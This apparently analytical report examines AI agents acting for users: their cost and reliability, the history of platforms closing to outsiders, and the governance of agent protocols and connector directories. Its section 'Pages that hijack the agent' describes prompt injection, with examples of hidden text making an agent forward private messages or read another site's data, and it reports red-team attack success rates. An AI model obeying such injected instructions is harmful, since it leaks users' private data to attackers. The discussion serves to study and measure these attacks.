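Operating a website through its pages usually costs more than calling an API. Some agents work from screenshots and others from the page's code (*WebFovea*, 2026). Suppose rescheduling an appointment takes 12 screens and each screenshot uses 1,500 tokens, the units in which providers charge for a model's work. An agent that sends each screenshot once uses 18,000 tokens. If it resends all the earlier screenshots at every step, it sends 78 in total (1 + 2 + … + 12) and uses 117,000 tokens. At $3 per million tokens, that costs 35 cents, while an API exchange of 1,000 tokens costs 0.3 cents. A patient might pay 35 cents to reschedule an appointment, but a company would not pay that much for each of a million records it had to move.

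Long tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If it gets each of 12 steps right 98% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it completes only about 78% of tasks. This calculation is pessimistic because agents can often notice and correct an error. They can also adapt to a redesigned page better than older scripts could, though Marro and Torr accept that a small change can still break a connection in ways that are hard to diagnose.

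Tests on live websites have produced lower scores than developers' reports suggested. OpenAI reported that Operator, its early browsing agent, completed 87% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark covering 15 sites such as Amazon and Google Flights. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) audited the benchmark for inconsistencies and measured a 68.6% success rate, with large differences between sites. *ClawBench* (2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live platforms, focusing on tasks that change something, such as submitting a form. Models that had done well on earlier benchmarks scored lower on these tasks.

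The most recent of these tests, *EverydayBench* (November 2026), set 77 tasks on the live web, fixed the criteria for success in advance and tried 23 combinations of model and software. The best passed 42 tasks, or 54.55%. The high-scoring agents most often lost points by claiming more than the page they cited supported, which is an error in reading the page rather than in operating it. An agent making a comparable error might tell the patient that cancellation is free when, according to the clinic's page, this applies only to first visits.

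All of these scores depend on the site as well as the agent's ability. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that an agent can fail on a live site because of its own limits or because the site blocks it or leaves out information. Better models will have fewer limits, but the site may have to remove the other obstacles itself.

### Pages that hijack the agent

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. For example, an attacker could hide a line of text in an email that causes an agent summarising the inbox to forward private messages to a stranger.

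A browser's same-origin policy stops one website from reading another's data, but an agent that can see every open tab may get around it. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes University of Washington researchers' tests of seven browsers with agents. In four, an instruction injected into one page could make the agent read data from other sites. In such a browser, a recipe page might extract a user's test results from a clinic's portal.

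*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public test in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models across 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply. All the models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, because participants could see the conversation before writing their text, which real attackers usually cannot.

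Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who can try many times may still get through. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which very strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded 99% of the time, so the model apparently resisted some attacks consistently.

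The table shows how rates for Anthropic's models changed. The 2025 figures come from Anthropic, the February 2026 figures from VentureBeat's account of a company report, and the September figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Agent controls | Attempts allowed | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks | 1.4% of attacks |
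| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Whole screen | 200 | 78.6% by the last attempt | 57.1% by the last attempt |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Whole screen | 200 per scenario | 2 of 14 scenarios | 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Browser | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts | 0% of attempts |

The whole-screen rate fell from 78.6% to 14% within seven months, which suggests a large improvement, though the attackers may have differed. The browser results are harder to compare because the 2025 attacker adapted to the model, while the September test used attacks developed against an older model. Anthropic warns that testing against fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. In its coding tests, Fable 5.1's failure rate without the extra safeguards rose from 9% with an older automated attacker to 57% with a stronger one.

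Independent work suggests that AI agents' resistance to prompt injection has improved but remains incomplete. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried 140 handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in multi-step browser tasks, and none succeeded. Earlier papers had reported success rates of 42% to 98%, mostly on older models and often with automatically optimised text. Yet attacks hidden in instruction files for coding agents succeeded up to 100% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 79% against GPT-5.4. OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

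Prompt injection can occur with or without the platform's consent, because an approved connector can also return an email or review that contains hidden instructions. This weakens prompt injection as an argument against permissionless access. However, a clinic that consents to access can issue a token limited to appointments, which reduces what a hijacked agent can reach.

Prompt injection is a stronger argument against small, independent agents. On a later version of Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Anthropic also runs separate software that looks for injected instructions and blocks risky actions. Without comparable protection, an agent advocate would free its user from a company's influence but expose them to a greater risk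 of theft.

### What each side needs to be true

Marro and Torr's prediction can hold only if agents complete ordinary errands much more reliably than the best one did on *EverydayBench* and resist attackers who adapt. Blocking agents must also be too expensive for services, or illegal. Even then, unless users could easily switch agents, the assistant's provider would replace the service as gatekeeper.

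The outcome that Kapoor and colleagues warn about would occur only if people entrusted most of their errands to one company's agent and that company could steer them without driving them away. Services could also prevent it by blocking agents, since a platform's agent cannot come between a clinic and its patients if the clinic keeps all agents out. The remedy that Kapoor and colleagues propose depends on more demanding conditions than their warning does, because independent agents would have to become about as capable and secure as the platforms' own, and services would have to let them in.

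Both could be right. An agent might spare the patient from using her clinic's awkward portal and her bank's app, but she might then be unable to switch to another agent. Much depends on how services treat a small company's agent compared with Google's or OpenAI's. If they block unknown agents but sign agreements with the largest providers, only people who use those providers' assistants will have dependable access.

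## Earlier platforms that opened up and later closed

A service that admits agents can later shut them out, and an assistant's provider that welcomes every connector may become more selective once it has enough of them. In a16z crypto's *Why decentralization matters*, the investor Chris Dixon describes such changes as part of a platform's "predictable life cycle". A young platform recruits as many users, developers and media companies as it can to build network effects. When growth slows, the easiest way to earn more is to extract data from users and compete with developers.

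Dixon's examples include how Microsoft treated Netscape and how Twitter treated independent Twitter apps. He invests in cryptocurrency networks, which he presents as the alternative. Also, a list of platforms that closed cannot show how many stayed open. Of five well-known cases, the social networks fit his account best. AOL moved from closed to open, and Google abandoned an open chat protocol although it had never dominated chat.

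### AOL and the web

From the early 1980s, Americans with a home computer and a phone line could subscribe to an online service such as CompuServe, Prodigy or, later, America Online (AOL). Subscribers read news, chatted and sent each other messages. *Battle of the Networks* (Zittrain, 2008) explains that an outside company needed CompuServe's approval to offer anything on it. CompuServe's main features barely changed between 1984 and 1994, while its subscribers increased from 100,000 to almost two million. The services did not connect to each other, so some people kept an email address on each.

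The internet began to accept ordinary commercial traffic in 1991. Peter Tattam, who worked in a psychology department in Tasmania, wrote a program that let Windows PCs connect to it, and Microsoft later built the same function into Windows 95. Because nobody had to approve a new website, shops found it easier to open one than to negotiate a place on a closed service, and CompuServe's Electronic Mall, intended as the only way to sell to its subscribers, disappeared.

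The closed services became internet providers, and AOL lost control over what its subscribers could reach well before they left. It had more than 26 million subscribers when it merged with Time Warner in 2001, according to the *Order* (2012) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

People could bypass AOL only because the phone company could not stop them. AT&T had once forbidden customers to attach other companies' devices to its phones. A court overturned the ban for one device, a plastic funnel that muffled conversations, and in the Carterfone case the FCC ruled that AT&T could not block any device that did not harm the network. Zittrain argues that if AT&T had won, it could have limited its lines to voice calls and allowed data only when it chose.

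AOL did keep one popular product, its instant messenger, closed. It blocked messages from rival services, citing security and privacy, according to Next TV's *AOL-TIME WARNER DEAL CLOSES*. When the FCC approved AOL's merger with Time Warner, it barred the company from offering advanced video messaging, though not text messaging, until it connected with rivals or showed that circumstances had changed. The FCC lifted the condition in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) because AOL's share of messaging had fallen from 100% in June 1999 to 58.5% in February 2003. Microsoft and Yahoo had launched their own messengers, and some people ran two or three at once.

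BellSouth, a phone company, objected that many of the rivals' users were also AOL users, who needed several programs only because AOL refused to connect to the others. The FCC replied that people who use several products are hardly locked in. Both had a point, because a second messenger was easy to install but network effects kept people from deleting AOL's. Copps and Adelstein (2003), the two dissenting commissioners, thought AOL had not proved that circumstances had changed enough.

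### Microsoft and the browser

Windows was open in that anyone could write programs for it, and PC makers could rearrange the desktop and add their own software. Microsoft took much of that freedom away from PC makers in the 1990s, after Netscape released its browser, Navigator.

*United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, explains why the Netscape Navigator browser threatened Microsoft's Windows operating system. Most people chose Windows because it had the most programs. But developers could write programs that ran inside a browser, on any operating system. If enough people used Navigator, developers would write for it, and buyers could then choose an operating system on quality and price alone.

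Microsoft's licences barred PC makers from removing the icon for its browser, Internet Explorer, or changing what customers saw when they first switched on a computer. Few makers wanted to add a second browser, because two icons confused beginners, who then phoned the maker's support line. In Windows 98, Microsoft also put browser code in the same files as essential Windows code, so deleting Internet Explorer would have crippled the computer.

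Microsoft also made deals with internet providers. It gave AOL an icon on the Windows desktop, and in return AOL stopped promoting other browsers and agreed to supply them to no more than 15% of its subscribers. Fourteen of the top fifteen providers in North America signed exclusive deals. Netscape could still mail disks or offer downloads, but it had lost the two cheapest ways to reach users.

In June 2001 the court upheld the finding that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly through most of these practices. It saw nothing unlawful in giving the browser away. It reversed a separate finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers. It also threw out an order to split the company, partly because the trial judge had given secret interviews to reporters. Six years had passed since the first disputed conduct, which the judges remarked "seems like an eternity in the computer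 industry".

A settlement that ran from 2002 to 2011 replaced the break-up. It protected PC makers that installed rival software and required Microsoft to disclose the Windows APIs that its own browser and similar products used. In *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011), the Department of Justice concluded that nearly every market for such products on desktop computers had become more competitive. The department was judging its own work, though, and it is hard to separate the settlement's effect from that of new browsers and smartphones. The remedy came too late for Netscape, whose treatment had prompted the case and which had lost almost all its users by about 2003.

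The EU tried a different remedy, a "choice screen" listing several browsers, which European Windows users with Internet Explorer as their default saw from March 2010. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Microsoft for non-compliance with browser choice commitments* (2013), people had downloaded 84 million browsers through it by November 2010, although some will have tried a new browser and gone back. Microsoft then left the screen out of a Windows update, and 15 million people did not see it between May 2011 and July 2012. The Commission fined the company €561 million, or about €37 per affected user. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) notes that the Digital Markets Act now requires choice screens for virtual assistants as well as for browsers and search engines.

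The damage to the web was limited because Microsoft did not own the format of web pages. Mozilla, a nonprofit that grew out of Netscape, could therefore build a browser, Firefox, that opened most existing sites. But Mozilla's independence has proved fragile. *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024) reports that Firefox lost 90% of its market share over a decade, and that about 88% of Mozilla's revenue came from search engines that paid to appear in the browser. Google, whose own browser now dominates, pays the most.

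This case only partly fits Dixon's account. Microsoft had dominated PC operating systems for years before it imposed these restrictions, which it did when a product running on Windows began to make Windows replaceable. On that reading, websites and phone makers are most likely to restrict assistants when people start using an assistant instead of the site or the phone's own software.

### Google Talk and XMPP

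XMPP is an open chat protocol that works much like email. Each user has an account on a server, and the servers pass messages to each other, an arrangement called federation. Google Talk, launched in 2005, supported XMPP, so its users could chat with people who used a small provider or ran a server at home. EFF recalled that Google praised federation in its documentation because it let people choose a provider for its features, quality and price and still talk to anyone.

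In May 2013 Google announced a replacement, Hangouts, that did not support XMPP. The blog Windows PBX (2013) quotes Google manager Nikhyl Singhal as saying that dropping a standard Google had helped pioneer was a difficult decision. Google cited new technical demands. EFF replied that a new protocol could also be public, and that Google could have published the Hangouts specifications.

Outsiders lost access gradually. Contacts on other servers stopped appearing as available to people who had moved to Hangouts, and Google did not tell either side why. For a while, Google account holders could still log in to the old service with an independent chat program. Google retired the Talk API in February 2015 (Disruptive Telephony, 2015), though some federation continued without encryption. The remaining federation ended in June 2017, according to *Google shutting down XMPP interoperability is a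 sad sign* (Psy-Q, 2017).

XMPP survived, and people could still use it with anyone outside Google, but this did little to help organisations whose members had Google accounts. On a mailing list for network staff, Jesse (2013), in *Introducing Google Cloud Messaging XMPP Endpoint*, expected that he would have to maintain three chat services, one each for Google, Microsoft and XMPP. He also saw a possible benefit, because Google had been drawing attention away from other work on open standards.

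Google may have dropped federation in 2013 because it was of little use to most Google users, whose contacts were largely on Google already. Dominance does not explain the decision, since Facebook, WhatsApp and Skype were all large at the time and Google was not the leading chat company. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) similarly argues that a company can adopt the AT Protocol, a newer open protocol used by the social network Bluesky, without adopting the cooperative habits of the people who built it.

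### Facebook, Twitter and Reddit

Around 2010 many social networks offered free APIs, and outside developers used them to build games, research tools and alternative apps. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) describes this period as a "golden age" for researchers that depended on the platforms' goodwill, since each platform decided what its API would return and could shut it down at any time. Unlike with XMPP, a developer who loses access to Facebook's API has no other provider, because only Facebook runs Facebook's servers.

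Facebook had the best reason to close its API, which once let an app read data about its user's friends as well as the user. A personality quiz collected data this way on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate, and the data reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook began to withdraw access to friends' data in 2014 and restricted access much further after the scandal broke in 2018. *Post-Post-API Age* reports that Facebook's restrictions removed practically every method of systematic data collection that its terms allowed.

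Platforms kept restricting access long after the scandal. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) notes that Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in August 2024. Meta had launched a replacement for approved researchers the year before. The paper finds that companies across four platforms restricted researchers' access while keeping or expanding commercial data deals, which suggests that privacy was not the only motive. It also finds that each restriction came within six months of a new AI product, but this is weaker evidence, because these companies released AI products so often that some would have fallen close to any restriction.

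Twitter cut off independent apps in January 2023 and then ended free use of its API. Reddit followed within months. 512 Pixels quotes Christian Selig, the small developer behind Apollo, a popular iPhone app for reading Reddit, as saying that Reddit would charge $12,000 for every 50 million requests and that Apollo had made 7 billion requests in the previous month. At that rate, the month's requests would have cost him about $1.7 million.

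| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 1,000 requests | $12,000 ÷ 50,000 | $0.24 |
| Apollo's monthly bill | 7 billion ÷ 50 million × $12,000 | $1.68 million |
| Apollo's yearly bill | $1.68 million × 12 | $20.2 million |
| Monthly cost of an average user | 344 requests × 30 days × $0.00024 | $2.48 |

An average user would therefore have cost Selig more than twice what he charged for a subscription, before any other expense. He paid the image site Imgur $166 for 50 million requests, about a seventieth of Reddit's price for the same number. Apollo and another well-known app, Reddit Is Fun, closed at the end of June 2023.

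Fortune (2023) reports that Reddit said 98% of apps would still pay nothing, and that it exempted moderators' tools and some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, disputed the $20 million estimate. But the estimate follows from Reddit's own rate of 24 cents, so any dispute must be about how many requests Apollo needed to make. In a call that Selig transcribed, he suggested, mostly as a joke, that if Apollo really cost Reddit $20 million a year, Reddit could buy him out for $10 million and recover the money in six months, but Reddit did not do so.

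Reddit's stated target was large companies. Engadget's *Reddit app developer says the site’s new API rules will cost him* quotes its argument that it need not give its data's value to "some of the largest companies in the world for free". A price per request is a poor way to single out such companies. At Reddit's rate, an agent that made ten requests to answer one question would cost about a quarter of a cent, which any assistant provider could afford, while Apollo's users cost far more because they browsed for hours.

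Some developers have kept collecting data after a platform told them to stop, and two of them ended up in court, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* and *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. For users of Apollo, a third-party Reddit app, the only dependable option was to go back to Reddit's own app or website.

### AMP

Google announced AMP (Accelerated Mobile Pages) in October 2015 as a way to make articles open faster on phones. It was a restricted form of HTML, the language of web pages, with tight limits on the scripts that slow pages down. Google stored copies of AMP pages on its own servers and began loading them before the reader tapped, so they appeared almost at once. The code was public, and anyone could produce or display AMP pages.

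Google made AMP an open format, but from 2016 Google Search generally required articles to use it to appear in the "Top Stories" row near the top of mobile results, which sent news sites a great deal of traffic. Publishers could ignore AMP only if they could do without those readers. Those who adopted it gave up some control over design and advertising, and their readers saw a Google address above the article. A company that ran a directory of connectors could do the same by publishing an open connector format and then ranking the connectors that used it above the others.

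Google stopped requiring AMP for Top Stories in 2021, after years of complaints from publishers and developers. It had already handed formal control of the project to an independent foundation. AMP became less restrictive while Google's share of search stayed very high, the reverse of what Dixon's life cycle predicts. The damage was limited because most publishers had kept a normal version of each article and could switch off the AMP version when its benefit ended.

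### Good reasons to close

Closed products have often worked better, at least at first. Zittrain, who favours open systems, describes FidoNet, a 1980s network of hobbyists' home computers that phoned each other at night to exchange messages. If the list of numbers contained a mistake, a computer could ring a stranger every two minutes at four in the morning. Zittrain accepts that CompuServe and its rivals suited most people better because they were more reliable and easier to use. They also knew who their users were and could expel anyone who misbehaved. The internet has no built-in identification, which has made wrongdoers hard to trace.

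Security was sometimes a real concern too. Before abandoning XMPP, Google briefly suspended federation as a security measure and then restored it, according to an EFF article reposted on a GNU (2013) mailing list. An assistant provider today can similarly cite prompt injection as a reason to vet its connectors.

A stated reason may be true and still not justify everything a company does in its name. The D.C. Circuit's method in the Microsoft case helps to identify which practices the reason justifies, even outside a courtroom. The accuser first has to show that a practice harms competition, not just one competitor. If the company then offers a justification, the accuser has to rebut it or show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Microsoft lost on mixing browser code with Windows code because it offered no justification, but won on sometimes overriding a user's choice of browser because the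 plaintiffs did not rebut its technical reasons.

By this method, Facebook had a strong case for withdrawing apps' access to data about users' friends, who had never agreed to share it with those apps. Privacy is a much weaker reason for closing CrowdTangle, which dealt with public posts. Reddit could reasonably charge AI companies, but its exemptions for moderators' tools show that it could set different terms for different uses, and it chose not to for apps like Apollo.

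### Why email and the web stayed open

Email has remained open for more than forty years, although large companies now run much of it. A Gmail user can write to someone whose email is hosted by a university, by a rival company or on a private server. The web outlasted both AOL and Internet Explorer, which accounted for over 90% of browser use in the early 2000s.

Email and the web each run on many separately written programs that follow the same rules. No single company owns the bodies that set those rules. The Internet Engineering Task Force maintains email's protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium long maintained HTML. When Microsoft let Internet Explorer stagnate, other browser makers could keep building on the published standards. Switching browsers was much harder where sites depended on Microsoft's own additions, as South Korean banks' sites did on its ActiveX technology.

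XMPP also had independent programs and a standards foundation, so these cannot be enough to keep a protocol open. The difference lies in how much a large provider loses by leaving, which is little when nearly everyone its users want to reach is already on its own service. Suppose a Google Talk user had 100 contacts, 95 of them also on Google. If Google ended federation, she could no longer message five of them. But if only 30 of the 100 people she emailed used Gmail, cutting Gmail off from other providers would stop her from emailing the other 70, and she would probably change provider.

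Ease of switching helped browsers more than it helped email. People can change browsers and open the same sites within minutes, but anyone who leaves Gmail loses an address that banks, friends and employers all have, unless they own its domain name. Email has also become harder to run independently, because the largest providers' spam filters often treat mail from small servers as suspicious.

Outside pressure played a part in several of these cases. Regulators stopped AT&T from blocking modems and Microsoft from punishing PC makers, and governments later required banks to open their records to other firms. Regulators need to monitor whether companies comply with such requirements, as the missing choice screen showed.

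The table sets these conditions against the position of AI assistants in December 2026. Only the first clearly holds.

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it failed or was missing | AI assistants now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers | Browsers, email | Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, where only the owner runs the servers | Holds. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compete, and people can download other models. |
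| A standard that no single firm controls | Email, the web | AMP in its early years; XMPP had one, but Google left anyway | Unknown. Shared protocols exist, but the Model Context Protocol is only about two years old. |
| Low cost of exit | Browsers, AMP pages with an ordinary copy | AOL's messenger, Google Talk | Partly holds. Chats and memories can move, but permissions and routines cannot. |
| Large firms need the outsiders | Email | Google Talk | Holds for big services that users would miss. An assistant can easily do without one clinic. |
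| Nobody can block the route to users | Phone lines after Carterfone | Windows PCs in the 1990s | Unknown. Device makers, browser makers and websites can all block agents, and courts are still deciding what users may insist on. |
| A duty to stay open that someone enforces | The US and EU remedies against Microsoft | The 14 months without a choice screen | Unknown for standalone assistants, which the Digital Markets Act may not cover. |

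## Open protocols for agents and who governs them

AI companies have published several protocols for agents since late 2024 and handed two of the most widely used to a nonprofit foundation. Like the rules behind email and the web, these protocols let separately written programs work together. However, each assistant's owner can still decide which services its users can find.

### How an assistant uses the Model Context Protocol

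Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers functions, known as tools, to assistants. A clinic could put one in front of its booking API, and a patient could then move her appointment through any assistant that supports MCP.

1. She adds the clinic's connector from a directory, or enters the server's address herself.
2. She logs in on the clinic's own page and approves a token for the assistant. The assistant has to check which login system sent the reply, because an attacker could otherwise substitute another.
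3. The assistant requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The list can depend on her permissions, so if she has approved only viewing appointments, it may leave out the tool for moving them.
4. The model chooses a tool from the descriptions and fills in the inputs. The assistant sends the call with her token.
5. The server checks the token, moves the appointment and returns a result, which the model puts into words for her.

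In simplified form, the assistant's call might look like this:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "move_appointment",
            "arguments": {"appointment": "A17",
                          "new_time": "2026-12-15 09:30"}}}
```

The clinic's server would then return:

```json
{"result": {"content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Moved to Tuesday 15 December, 9:30."}],
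            "isError": false}}
```

If someone else has taken the 9:30 slot, the server returns an error with the reason, and the model can try 10:00. If the clinic charges for late changes, the server can return a question instead of a result. The assistant then asks the patient whether she accepts the charge and repeats the call with her answer.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these calls, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them on its own. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. It also lets the assistant's maker present tools in any way it likes. A company can therefore comply with MCP whether it offers its users every MCP server or only twenty.

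The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has spread quickly. A July post on its blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building with it. Automated systems download these kits repeatedly, so the figure does not measure the number of developers or users. The same post announced a version in which each request carries everything the server needs to process it, which makes large services easier to run. That version broke some existing software, but the project now promises at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature.

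### Who can change MCP

Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Its top-tier members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2025).

A member's influence depends on what it pays. The Agentic AI Foundation publishes these terms:

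| Tier | Fee for existing Linux Foundation members | Seats on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One each, for at most eight members. All eight places are taken. |
| Gold | $200,000 | One shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | None listed |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and public bodies) | Free | None, and no votes |

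The Agentic AI Foundation had 247 members in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Eight companies are entitled to eight of the nine seats on its governing board. The other 239 members share the ninth, which Shopify holds, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page. A patients' charity could join for free but could not vote.

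The foundation's board sets its strategy but does not write the rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The project's governance document gives that job to maintainers, who serve as individuals and keep their roles if they change employer. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to this structure, and those changes need approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation company that houses the project.

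One lead maintainer, David Soria Parra, co-invented MCP and works at Anthropic. The core maintainers include Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Clare Liguori of AWS, who joined in April, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Soria Parra has a veto as an individual, although no company has one in its own name.

MCP's licence limits the lead maintainers' power by letting anyone copy the specification, change it and publish the result without permission. But a clinic would gain little from a new version that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not support. The companies with the most users therefore have strong influence over MCP, whatever the foundation's rules are.

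### Protocols for other parts of an errand

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a hypothetical restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The restaurant's agent reads its stock records through MCP and gets quotes from suppliers' agents through Agent2Agent (A2A). It then places the order through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) and pays using the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

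A2A lets agents from different organisations delegate tasks to each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei's phone assistant already uses A2A to hand tasks to agents inside apps. With A2A, a clinic's agent could negotiate a time with the patient's agent over several messages, whereas an MCP server normally just runs the function requested.

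Two protocols, WebMCP and NLWeb, are for websites. WebMCP lets a page offer tools to an agent in the browser. A clinic's appointments page could declare a function for moving a booking, and the agent would call it instead of looking for the right button. NLWeb lets people and agents ask a site questions in ordinary language. It draws on the structured data that many sites already publish for search engines. A site that uses NLWeb also works as an MCP server.

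The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, competes with Google's UCP. Both define how an agent fills a basket and checks out. AP2 covers proof that the buyer agreed. For example, a buyer might sign an instruction to buy a grey lamp for under $100, and the shop and the payment company could later compare that instruction with what the agent bought.

Web Bot Auth lets a website verify which company operates an agent. The operator publishes a public key, the agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the site checks the signature. An impostor that copies the agent's name still cannot produce its signature. The signature does not identify the user or prove that the user sent the agent.

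| Protocol | Started by | Licence or terms | Governing body | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic, 2024 | Apache 2.0 | Agentic AI Foundation | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot |
| A2A | Google, 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Agentic AI Foundation, since August 2026 | More than 150 organisations support it |
| WebMCP | Google and Microsoft engineers, 2025 | Terms of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | A W3C community group | Chrome began testing it in early 2026 |
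| NLWeb | Microsoft, 2025 | MIT | Microsoft at launch | Tripadvisor, Shopify and Eventbrite were early users |
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe, 2025 | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI and Stripe at launch | Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, for selected marketplaces |
| UCP | Google, with Shopify and large retailers, 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Google and its partners at launch | Designed for checkout in AI Mode and Gemini |
| AP2 | Google, 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Google at launch | More than 60 companies backed the launch |
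| Web Bot Auth | Cloudflare, 2025 | Terms of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | An IETF working group | OpenAI's cloud browser and some Google-Agent requests |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard licences that let anyone use, change and sell the material. Supporter counts are weak evidence of adoption, because a company can endorse a protocol long before its customers use it.

### Five tests of openness

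Companies call all of these protocols open, but a protocol can be open in some respects and closed in others. The main protocols differ on five tests of openness.

1. Free specification: anyone may read the rules and build on them without paying or asking.
2. Shared governance: no single company can change the rules alone.
3. Several implementations: competing companies have written programs that work together under the rules.
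4. Open listing: any service that meets published criteria can reach an assistant's users on the same terms as its rivals.
5. Open identity: an agent can show who operates it without first getting one particular company's approval.

The last two rows of the table apply the tests to the directories in which people find connectors for ChatGPT and Claude.

| | Free specification | Shared governance | Several implementations | Open listing | Open identity |
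|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Yes | Partly. Two people can veto changes. | Yes | Not covered | Yes, though a service can refuse unknown agents |
| A2A | Yes | Yes, mostly among large companies | Yes | Not covered | Yes, through signed agent cards |
| WebMCP | Yes | Partly. Browser makers lead the work. | Few so far | Yes. Sites publish their own tools. | Not covered |
| NLWeb | Yes | No, at launch | Few so far | Yes. Sites run it themselves. | Not covered |
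| ACP and UCP | Yes | Limited at launch | Many shops, few assistants | No. The assistant's owner chooses the shops. | Shops choose which agents to accept |
| AP2 | Yes | No, at launch | Few so far | Not covered | Mainly covers the buyer's approval |
| Web Bot Auth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not covered | Partly. Anyone can sign, but sites choose whom to trust. |
| ChatGPT directory | The rules are public | No | No | Partly | OpenAI verifies developers |
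| Claude directory | The rules are public | No | No | Partly | Anthropic reviews developers |

All the protocols pass the first test, which is the easiest for a company to meet. Open listing is the hardest to secure through a protocol because it depends on what an assistant's owner shows the assistant's users. WebMCP and NLWeb avoid the directory by putting tools on the service's own site, but the agent still has to choose that site.

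### What the directories allow

OpenAI opened its directory to outside developers in December 2025 (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). It now calls the entries plugins, and many of them contain MCP servers. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* would exclude some services that fully comply with MCP.

For example, the guidelines bar plugins from collecting or processing protected health information. In the US, that probably includes a clinic's record of a named patient's dermatology appointment. The clinic could therefore build an MCP server that works perfectly and still be unable to list it. The guidelines also exclude plugins that handle government identifiers, such as social security numbers, or carry out money transfers.

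Other rules affect competition. A plugin should do something that ChatGPT's own features do not, so if OpenAI added restaurant booking, a booking company's plugin might no longer qualify. That would be a form of self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products over rivals'. Plugins may sell physical goods but not subscriptions or digital content, and they may not send users to a page to upgrade an existing plan.

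Neither company's directory allows much interoperability without the service owner's permission. OpenAI rejects plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to someone else's service. Anthropic's directory requires developers to show that they own or control the APIs their connectors use. If the clinic does not want a connector, a volunteer cannot list one on patients' behalf.

Anthropic also bars listed software from extracting data from Claude's memory or chat history. The rule protects private conversations from careless or malicious developers, but it also prevents a listed tool from making switching easier by continuously copying a user's memories to a rival assistant.

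### Fees and ranking

Listing in Claude's directory is free, and Anthropic promises in its partner guide that it always will be. OpenAI's guidelines set no listing fee either, but they forbid plugins from charging people more for using a service through ChatGPT. This protects users from surcharges, but if OpenAI ever took a commission, the rule would spread the cost to people who shop elsewhere.

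Suppose a shop needs to receive an average of $100 for each lamp after commission, and sells half its lamps through ChatGPT, where it pays a hypothetical 10% commission. If it could set separate prices, it would charge $111.11 in ChatGPT and $100 elsewhere. With one price for everyone, it has to charge $105.26. ChatGPT users then pay less than they would with separate prices, and customers on the shop's own website pay more. Nobody has a reason to avoid the commission by buying direct. The guidelines allow temporary discounts on other platforms, which would soften the effect.

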